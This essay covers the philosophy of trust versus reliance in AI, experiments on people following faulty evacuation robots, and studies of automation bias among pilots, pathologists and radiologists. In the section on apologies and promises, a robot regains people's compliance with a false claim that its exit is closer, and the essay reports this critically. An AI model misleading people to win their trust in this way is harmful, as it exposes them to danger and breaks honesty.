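Suppose a designer builds a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the most common tumours. It works exactly as designed, but it fails as a cancer-detection program, because people keep making such programs to find tumours.

This program is a problem for Hawley's account. If a machine's commitments are whatever its designer built it to do, the program keeps all of them and counts as trustworthy. A self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere also counts as trustworthy, because it has no commitments to break. The functional account avoids both results and also explains why different systems owe people different things. For example, a credit-scoring system may have to explain its refusals so that applicants can improve their scores, while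 a diagnostic system may owe patients less explanation if they would understand little of it.

The problem with this account is that it also applies to knives. A sharp knife meets its obligations and a blunt one doesn't, but nobody thinks the blunt knife has betrayed the cook. Ryan could accept the entire account as a theory of reliability, and a useful one, because it sets out what a system ought to be reliable at without leaving that entirely to the designer. But it doesn't supply what Baier thought mere reliance lacks.

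### A separate kind of trust for machines

Another reply is that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something further that reassures a person who is vulnerable and uncertain about what will happen. Between people, that may be good will or a moral obligation. With AI, it consists of features such as fairness, transparency, respect for the user's autonomy and human oversight. Premise 1 then holds only for trust between people, and premises 2 and 3, even if true, are irrelevant.

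Defenders of this view think AI, unlike a lift or a thermostat, needs its own notion of trust because it acts more independently, often for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and is used in decisions that greatly affect people's lives.

This seems to settle the question by definition. Both notions require "something further", but that something is completely different in each. Most of the features required on the AI side could be included in the standard for reliability. For example, a system that detects melanoma equally well on every skin tone is reliable for more patients, and we don't seem to need a second concept to describe that.

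Defenders of the word "trustworthy" argue that if "reliable" came to include ethics, designers might treat ethical problems as technical ones and people would escape responsibility. Ryan fears the same consequence from "trustworthy". Both sides want to hold people responsible but disagree about which word would help. Surveys or court records might settle that better than conceptual analysis.

### Agency without feelings, and trust without questions

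Some philosophers attack premise 2 by using a weaker notion of agency. Durán and Pozzi describe how Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI, by analogy with the Berlin key, a door key that its user cannot remove without locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so it is an agent in a weak sense, and an AI system is at least as much of one. But Durán and Pozzi ask whether such minimal agency could carry responsibility. It seems that it could not, since nobody would blame the key for locking someone out.

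Ferrario and colleagues leave motives out and define simple trust as reliance without monitoring. A doctor trusts a new system in this sense if she checks its recommendations for a while, finds them good and stops checking. Durán and Pozzi object that people also rely on things without checking them, so the definition doesn't separate trust from reliance.

The Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, discusses a similar idea, that trusting an object means relying on it unquestioningly. For example, we can put an alarm clock out of our minds because we have every reason to believe that it will do exactly what we set it to do. People do rely on objects in this way, whether or not it should be called trust, but it gets them into trouble when the object is less predictable than a clock. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, points out that an unquestioning attitude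 also conflicts with transparency, because people who have stopped asking questions about an object have no use for explanations of it.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Ryan never objected to trusting the people who build AI. Buyers on eBay rely on the website and its algorithms, he says, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Margit Sutrop, in Durán and Pozzi's summary, goes further, arguing that people who talk of trusting AI are really talking about the individuals and institutions responsible for it. Philip Nickel takes a middle position. In his view, a doctor who lets a system decide part of a case expects it to work as it should, but its designers are obliged to make it do so, and she trusts them through the system.

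The philosopher Onora O'Neill's work suggests how to judge those institutions. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British parliament, she argues that "more trust is not an intelligent aim", and gives the example of people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She says we should aim to place trust well and refuse it well, by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, an account of an event she introduced, gives the same three criteria in a discussion of business. Honesty is the criterion that applies least to a machine and most to its maker, because the company selling a classifier can lie about its error rate but the classifier itself can't.

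Hawley would have doubted that we can move our trust from the machine to the company. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If it doesn't, the move only replaces one thing we can rely on with another. Everyday resentment suggests that the distinction does apply, however. In an example that Ryan discusses, a passenger who gets poor service resents the airline without resenting any particular member of its staff, and it would be odd to tell her she is mistaken.

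Two other problems are harder to dismiss. Durán and Pozzi note that the makers of a system that keeps learning can't always foresee what it will do, so a harmful output doesn't necessarily mean that anyone betrayed a trust. The second problem is that a maker's good character is only indirect evidence about its product, since an honest and careful company can still release a classifier that performs badly at a particular clinic.

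Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, try to keep the focus on the system by treating it as part of an institution. In their view, previous accounts either allow only full agents to be trustworthy or reduce trustworthiness to reliability. On their account, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or harm. A system that helps decide who gets a loan could be trustworthy in this sense, unlike a mere tool. This seems the most promising version of the institutional view, because it requires evidence about the system as well as its owner.

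### A thermostat, a medical classifier and a chatbot

The positions lead to different conclusions about particular machines, such as a thermostat, a classifier that checks photographs for melanoma, and a chatbot that responds to a user's secret with "I'll keep this between us".

| What trust requires | Thermostat | Medical classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good will | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only, unless it has a will |
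| A commitment | None made | Made by the maker or the hospital, if anyone | Its words look like one |
| Good will or responsibility (Ryan) | Reliance only | Reliance only | Reliance only |
| Meeting obligations that come from its function | Trustworthy if it holds the temperature | Trustworthy if it finds melanomas | Unclear whether secrecy is part of its function |
| Reliability plus ethical features | Too simple to qualify | Trustworthy if also fair and open to oversight | Trustworthy if it also protects privacy |
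| No questioning or monitoring | Fits well | Fits once the doctor stops checking | Fits badly, because its output is hard to predict |
| Trustworthy people behind it | Trust the manufacturer | Trust the developer and the hospital | Trust the company that holds the conversation |

The thermostat is a useful test for accounts that allow trust in machines. If an account makes a thermostat trustworthy in the same sense as a friend, it fails to distinguish trust from reliance, which is what it set out to explain. The functional account has this problem, and so does the definition of trust as reliance without monitoring.

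The disagreement over the classifier is mostly about vocabulary. Everyone agrees that it should find melanomas, that it should work for all the clinic's patients, and that someone should be held responsible if it doesn't.

The chatbot is a harder case because its words invite full trust. When Baier confides in a friend, she trusts the friend to listen and keep the matter private, and leaves her some discretion about when to share it. A chatbot's user may expect the same, but an ordinary chatbot does not control whether the company stores the conversation, who can read it or what the law can force the company to hand over. On Hawley's account, if the chatbot's reply is not a commitment, there is nothing to trust, and if it is one, the chatbot is untrustworthy because it lacks the competence to keep it. Either way, the user should not tell it her secret unless she has good reason to trust the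 company.

### Whether language models and agents have motives

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI (systems for specific tasks) because he regarded general AI as speculative. He defended premise 2 partly by describing machines that follow criteria and rules from their developers. That description poorly fits a language model, which learns most of its behaviour from a huge amount of text, and an agent built on one, which may choose its own steps towards a goal.

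Premise 2 may still be true. A model trained on human writing will produce kind sentences because kind people write them, whether or not anything matters to the model, so those sentences are weak evidence of good will. An agent's persistence in booking a flight isn't much better evidence, since a blackmailer can be persistent too. Good will would require the user's interests to matter to the machine for their own sake.

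Ryan thinks a system that feels nothing cannot care, because caring requires conscious feeling. Lewis and Marsh, whose work Durán and Pozzi survey, judge agency by how a system functions and consider it human exceptionalism to rule machines out. Better performance won't settle the disagreement, because the two sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it cares.

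Recent writers haven't settled on how to classify these systems. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, class chatbots as cognitive artefacts, or tools for thinking. Isaac separates moral trust, which expects honesty or benevolence, from epistemic trust, which expects sound knowledge, and thinks only epistemic trust suits AI. Even then, the trust is in the whole system of people, data and technology. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, note that science needs both trust among experts and reliance on instruments, then raise the question of trust for large general-purpose models and AI agents. An agent may propose and run an experiment as a colleague would without having a colleague's commitments.

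Agents come closer to meeting one of Baier's conditions. A chatbot that can send emails on a user's behalf has some practical discretion over her secrets, so it matters how the chatbot tends to use that discretion, as well as what the company does. Agents give less reason to doubt premise 3, because Ryan's reasons for holding makers responsible apply at least as strongly to a system that acts without asking.

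### What the dispute changes for a user

The choice between "trust" and "rely" changes very little for the family doctor with the photographs of moles. She needs to know how often the system misses melanomas in patients like hers and how much harm a miss would do, which she can't learn from any theory of trust.

The dispute does change what she should count as evidence. A friendly tone or a promise on the screen gives her no good reason to expect good will. If the system fails her, she should demand an explanation from the people who built it, sold it or chose it for the clinic.

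In Ryan's example, the women on the employer's staff know that he behaves well because he fears the law, so they know to worry if the law changes. Someone who knew only his record of good conduct would not expect his behavior to change. Likewise, whether or not a machine has motives, its record is a safer guide when users also know what its good performance depends on. If the classifier relies on features of one clinic's camera, the doctor needs to know that before the clinic replaces the camera.

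## People who followed a faulty robot in a staged fire

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) let people watch a robot lose its way in an office building. Minutes later, they staged a fire and offered the same robot as a guide to the exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed it. But in one of the team's online simulations, most people who had seen a robot take a detour refused to follow it when a fire alarm sounded.

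### The detour, the smoke and the back exit

The volunteers were mostly college students, and none knew that the study involved an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers asked them to follow a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It took some volunteers straight to the room, but led others into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

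The volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

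The researchers expected people to ignore the robot if they had seen it fail. Wagner and colleagues were testing a theory of trust in which the risk of following a robot is the possible loss multiplied by the probability that the robot will fail. A bad detour should raise that probability, and therefore the risk, until following the robot no longer seems worthwhile.

Robinette, Li and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it perform poorly minutes before. Thirteen people is a small group, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If only half of all people would follow a robot after seeing it perform poorly, the chance of all 13 doing so would be about 1 in 8,000. The true rate could still be well below 100%, since the exact 95% confidence interval goes down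 to about 75%.

### Forty-two people, and counts that disagree

The researchers also ran smaller, exploratory versions with worse failures, which brought the total to 42 people. For several participants, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and a robot that gave wrong directions during the emergency (six people). If those were the only extra versions, five people saw the broken robot.

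The wrong directions led towards a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not take the safe option of leaving the way they had come in, and some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors like this during the emergency, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

Its press release also quotes Robinette as saying that all of the volunteers followed the robot, which is true only of the 26 in the main experiment. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), he says that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues (2018) report that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by the robot after it had failed, and that all 13 did when it hadn't. That makes 40 people who followed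 or waited, one more than in Robinette's count, and neither source explains the difference.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so the two or three who left on their own must have been among the 16 in the exploratory versions. The figure of 27 out of 29 seems to combine the 13 people who saw a detour with the 16 who saw other failures, though it is easy to misread as the result of a single experiment.

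### Whether the robot's advice was wrong

In the main experiment, the robot took a detour that wasted the volunteers' time, but it did get them to the right room. When the alarm sounded, it pointed to a real exit, and as far as anyone could tell, following its directions would have got them out. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, which gave them some reason to try another way out.

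This may be over-trust, though it isn't over-reliance in the strict sense. A robot that couldn't go straight to a conference room had given her little reason to expect it to find the best way out of a fire. The dark room is a much clearer case of bad advice, but only six people faced it.

The researchers also wanted people to follow robots when the robots were right. People often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, or walk past a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. A robot that led them to an unfamiliar exit might save lives, but this would depend on the same willingness to follow that seemed worrying in the experiment.

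### Robots in an online maze

The online experiments gave people a more explicit choice. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to find the exit of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, found it only after a long search, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would.

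The 106 participants in the first experiment could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero by 90 seconds. Participants read that people with a good robot typically earned about $1.00, people with a bad robot about nothing, and people without a robot about $0.50. With these payoffs, relying on a good robot is better than going alone, which is better than relying on a bad one. Wagner and colleagues treat this ordering as one of the conditions for a situation that calls for trust.

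If the robot guides well with probability p, the average bonus for using it is p × $1.00, which is more than $0.50 only when p is greater than one half. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have stopped using the robot after a bad first round, unless she thought it more likely than not to guide well in the next.

Of the 60 people who had followed a bad robot in the first round, 42 chose it again. The share who used the robot fell by 30 percentage points, while the share who said they trusted it fell by 53. Of the 42, 20 either denied trusting the robot or said that trust had played no part in their decision, and 12 of those 20 said they were curious. Others thought a poor guide was better than none, or expected the robot to do better this time. Only about half of all participants named money as their main motive, which helps explain why the calculation predicted their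 choices so badly.

The second experiment replaced the bonus with an imaginary emergency. The 129 participants read that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Fewer accepted the robot at the start (69.8%, compared with 84.9% in the bonus version), and many said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. After poor guidance, people acted on their distrust this time: reported trust again fell by 53 points, but use of the robot fell by 50. The robot was also different, with arms and a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so the change of motive may not be the only reason for the larger drop in use.

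These results apply to failures that people could recognise. In pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others did not understand that a robot repeatedly hitting a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these failures from the experiments because participants took too long to notice them or never did.

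### A fire alarm in a simulated office

The online study closest to the staged fire used a virtual office. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot lead participants to a meeting room, either directly or by way of another room. The participants then read that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, and they had 30 seconds to do so. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

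After direct guidance, 71% followed the robot. After a detour, 24% did. The contrast with the real building is striking:

| Experiment | Followed or used the robot after good guidance | Followed or used it after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze with a bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Online maze with an imaginary emergency | 97% | 50% |
| Simulated office with a fire alarm | 71% | 24% |
| Real building with smoke (main experiment) | 100% | 100% |

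The maze figures cover only people who had already chosen the robot once, so they are not directly comparable with the office figures. But the last two rows cover nearly the same sequence of events, and the lower bound of the confidence interval for the real building, 75%, is still far above 24%.

The online participants read that they could take any path they wished and that their pay did not depend on their choice. The volunteers in the real building, who weren't expecting an emergency, had no such reminder. The online participants also seem to have noticed the exit sign, which few people in the real building did. Of the 149 people across all versions of the office simulation who did not follow the robot, 126 took the nearby marked exit.

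The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link from another room.

### Apologies and promises

The office simulation tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake. The analysis included 319 participants in eight groups. In five of the groups, the robot displayed a message in a speech bubble after taking a detour. In four of these, it apologised for taking so long or promised to be a better guide, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. In the fifth, the message read "This exit is closer" and appeared during the emergency.

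Neither the apology nor the promise made a significant difference when it appeared on arrival. When shown during the emergency, all three messages worked, and people followed the robot about as often as if it had never taken a detour. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot. Robinette and colleagues suggest that people may discount a promise about "next time" because there may never be one, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision they are making now.

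The evidence about timing is less uniform than the paper's title implies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late apology did not do significantly better than the early apology (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply only to people who took the message in. Excluding them may also have left the message groups with more attentive people than the groups that saw no message, which had nothing to remember.

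People's willingness to follow the robot recovered although its navigation had not improved, so any trust that the messages restored was unwarranted. The claim that the robot's exit was closer was false, since both exits were about equally far away, and participants did not try to check it. The same claim would presumably have worked just as well if the robot had been pointing to a blocked door.

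### Later evacuations

People also followed evacuation robots in later studies. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm for 112 unsuspecting people, some alone and some in groups. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Overall, 95.28% followed. That percentage fits 101 out of 106 better than any fraction of 112, so the researchers presumably excluded a few people. People got out faster in conditions where several robots shared the task.

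The study's abstract mentions no mistake by the robot before the alarm. The 95% figure is therefore evidence that people readily follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit, but not that they follow one that has already made a mistake. The similar percentages are not enough to make the study a replication of the 2016 result.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tests whether virtual evacuations are a good guide to real ones. In this preregistered study, the researchers used virtual reality to repeat an evacuation they had earlier staged in a real building. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were all close to the real-world results. This counts against the idea that people ignore virtual robots simply because they are virtual. But virtual reality is more immersive than a maze on a web page, and this abstract also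 describes no earlier failure, so the gap between 24% and 100% remains unexplained.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner adds that this was the only evaluation of a physical robot in an evacuation experiment with human subjects outside his own group's research. Nearly all the high figures therefore come from overlapping teams using similar methods, and it would be valuable for an independent team to run a similar experiment.

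### Whether following the robot showed trust

When asked whether they had trusted the robot in the staged fire, 81% of participants indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues are skeptical of this answer because they think participants worked it out afterwards from what they had done. A person who has just followed a robot through smoke may find it easier to say that she trusted it than that she didn't think about it.

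In another of their experiments, 128 people read short stories about investing, navigating and hiring, and said whether the choice in each story showed trust. When a story met the researchers' conditions for trust, participants called it trust 93% of the time. When a story didn't meet them, for example because the character had no real choice, participants still called it trust about a third of the time. People apparently use the word loosely, so their saying that they trusted something is weak evidence that they did.

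The researchers' definition of trust requires a person to recognise that she has an alternative. Many participants in the staged fire did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. If they saw only one way out, they didn't weigh the robot's record against anything. They knew about the door they had come in by, but it was beyond a smoke-filled hallway, and they may never have considered it. Wagner and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, possibly because of stress hormones. In his 2021 review, Wagner calls people in such situations "pliable" and says they react to a robot without considering its performance.

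Several participants dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Wagner's slides also report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. This weakens the claim that people trusted the robot with their lives, since someone who believes there is no fire has nothing to fear from following it. But that person also has no particular reason to follow it and could just as well have walked back to the entrance, so disbelief doesn't explain why everyone followed the robot.

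The volunteers may have followed the robot out of obedience to the experimenter. The researchers had asked them to follow it at the start, and a volunteer who suspected that the alarm was staged might reasonably have assumed that the instruction still applied. She may also have been trusting the university, rather than the robot, not to hurt her. The broken-robot version offers some evidence against this explanation. An experimenter had told people in that version that the robot had broken down, which should have made them hesitate if they were trying to please the experimenter. But the group was tiny, and nobody told them to stop following the robot.

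The researchers suggested that under time pressure the robot had become an "authority figure". Wagner told Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to think robots know more than they do. The robot was lit up, pointing and labelled as an emergency guide. But the robot in the simulated office also had arms and signs identifying it as an emergency guide, and three-quarters of the people who had seen it take a detour ignored it. If authority is the explanation, it must depend on more than the label, perhaps on the presence of a physical robot and real smoke.

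Nearly everyone followed the robot, whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so comparing followers with non-followers can't show why people followed. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by showing volunteers the marked exit on the way in, or by replacing the robot with a plain illuminated arrow. For now, narrowed attention seems the best supported explanation, because it fits both the fact that few people noticed the exit sign and the contrast with the online participants, who had read that they could go any way they liked.

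### Odd requests, a locked door and random advice

Narrowed attention cannot fully explain why people comply with faulty robots, because they also do so when there is no emergency. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which participants complied with an odd request from a robot that had already made errors. Salem and colleagues treated such compliance as a measure of trust, but the staged fire casts doubt on that inference. A polite person may grant an odd but harmless request in a laboratory without believing that the robot is competent.

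Booth and colleagues (2017) stationed a robot outside the locked doors of a student dormitory, with no experimenter in view, and had it ask passers-by to help it get in. The students did not know they were in an experiment. Groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen participants identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in.

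It is hard to describe those 13 people as trusting, because they had thought of a way the robot might kill people and still opened the door. Perhaps they considered the danger too remote to act on, or perhaps refusing felt awkward. Wagner and colleagues similarly conclude that people may defer to a robot without trusting it. The experiment also makes it seem less necessary to explain such deference as obedience to a researcher, although holding a door open demands much less than following a robot through smoke.

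In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied people who could see an alternative to following the robot, which was their own first answer. Participants in a simulated military task decided whether each image showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions, and they ended up substantially less accurate than they had been alone. The task was difficult and the images were ambiguous, so participants may have doubted themselves more than they trusted the robot, but they clearly treated random advice as if it contained information.

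Why people follow a robot guide matters to anyone who installs one, because the reason determines what would help. People who follow it because they haven't seen another exit need a brighter exit sign, and a notice about the robot's error rate would not help them. If people instead assume that the robot has information they lack, they need to know how often it has been wrong, preferably before an emergency.

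## Automation bias: how people come to stop checking

The volunteers in the staged fire had spent only a few minutes with their robot. Pilots, radiologists and drivers may use the same automated system for years, and most of the time it works. People who depend on such a system often miss the occasional failure, even when the evidence is in front of them. Researchers call this complacency or automation bias, depending on what went wrong.

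### Failing to check and failing to weigh

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means relying on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

Suppose a family doctor uses an AI system that flags photographs of moles that may be melanomas. She is complacent if she stops checking the unflagged photographs even though the system misses enough melanomas to make checking worthwhile. If the system flags a harmless freckle and she refers the patient because of the flag, without considering what the photograph shows, she is showing automation bias.

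Complacency and automation bias can each occur without the other. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for a day, didn't check the ship's position well enough, but they had no wrong recommendation to weigh. A doctor who studies every photograph isn't complacent, but she still shows automation bias if she lets the flag determine her conclusion.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first time automation failed after a series of correct outputs. They associate failures that give wrong advice with automation bias, and failures that give no advice with complacency. This roughly matches the distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission. The match isn't exact, since someone may also follow wrong advice because she has stopped checking.

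### Students in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on both errors is by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each on a simple simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick throughout, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

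Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other half had only the gauges and the map.

There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, said nothing about six, and gave a wrong direction on six. The students' average results were:

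| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 right | 71.85 right |
| Six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| Six events with a wrong direction from the aid | 3.92 directions followed (65%) | No directions to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.67 right | 83.68 right |

The second row shows the errors of omission. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so a dull or difficult task can't explain the difference between 41% and 3%. The third row shows the errors of commission. Only one student resisted all six wrong directions, and 23% followed every one.

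But the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. The aided students' average of 88.67 was almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying the aid every time, so having a person involved added almost nothing.

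The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directions were right, when the true figure for each was 94%. They still followed it more than their estimates justified, given that they also had gauges they knew to be perfect. Over-trust, in the sense of thinking too highly of the system, is therefore a poor explanation of their errors.

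Responsibility may be a better explanation. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who estimated that the aid had failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text states the opposite, but the labels in her table support this reading.) They may have checked more because they distrusted the aid, or noticed more failures because they checked more.

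Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a press account of the research, gives several explanations for automation bias that Skitka and her colleagues considered: people prefer the option that takes the least thought, they make less effort when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as a teammate or an authority. In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a human teammate would reduce errors. Pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, although the second member of each pair also had arithmetic to do.

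Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

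### Attention, workload and long runs of correct output

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A student chasing a target with a joystick has to look away from the target to read a gauge. Since the aid usually alerts her when something happens on a gauge, the gauges are the obvious thing to neglect. Automation bias also involves attention. A person may never look at the evidence against the aid's advice, or may look at it without taking it in.

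Long runs of correct output lead people to check less, which is called learned carelessness. A person skips a check and nothing bad happens, so she skips more. When she notices a failure, her trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Complacency was much weaker when the automation's reliability varied over time than when it stayed constant.

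Experience with a system can mislead people about how much they need to check it. If the doctor's AI errs at random in one case in 100, there is a 37% chance that it will make no errors in her first 100 cases, so that even careful checking would find none. If a check catches 80% of errors, she will catch about one error every 125 cases by checking them all, but only about one every 625 cases by checking one in five. Unless she learns of errors in some other way, checking less will make the system seem five times as reliable, which may lead her to check even less.

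### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a related problem for people who supervise automated processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But because the machine does the routine work, the operator no longer practises the skills needed to take over. Watching for rare failures is also tiring. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although automation was partly meant to require less of them.

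The problem gets worse as the automation gets better. Suppose the doctor sees 2,000 photographs a year. If her system errs once in 100 cases, she has 20 chances a year to practise catching an error, but if it errs once in 10,000, she has one chance every five years. The better system is still safer overall, but she gets almost no practice at catching the errors that remain.

In the two medical experiments described next, experienced specialists relied less on AI than people with less experience. They presumably gained much of that experience by making judgements without AI. If new specialists train with AI from their first day, years in the job may not protect them as well against relying on it too much.

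### Pathologists who changed a right answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree.

Each expert first judged 20 images without AI help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system, and its errors were real rather than staged. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because its training data came from only one of the three image collections.

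The AI helped on average. Without time pressure, the experts' estimates missed the true value by an average of 13.55 percentage points alone and 11.74 with the AI. With the countdown, the average errors were 15.29 and 12.23 points.

To identify automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value. One common method of DNA sequencing requires at least that percentage. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 had crossed this threshold from the expert's unaided estimate to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a right estimate wrong in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

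The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, but when experts crossed the threshold to agree with it, they were wrong more often than right. Both results are possible because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it crosses the threshold. If the true value is 60%, an expert who moves from 80% to 65% becomes much more accurate without crossing it. A move from 27% to 23% is small but may change whether the laboratory runs the test.

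The 7% is 38 out of all 560 cases. The chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice would be higher, because it would be calculated only from the cases in which the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong, and there must have been far fewer than 560 of these. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give 27% and then 23% without any advice. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

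Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors did seem larger under time pressure, averaging 27.79 points from the true value compared with 19.42 without it. With so few cases and such a wide spread, that gap could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues present these figures as descriptive only. They have better evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

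More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone, though the effect of that confidence was small. Experts who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor sign that she has checked it.

### Radiologists and an invented AI

A well-known mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced much larger effects, though it is now dated as far as the technology goes and used no real AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

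| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from correct suggestions, which will have raised the radiologists' scores in the first column above what they could do alone. But even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

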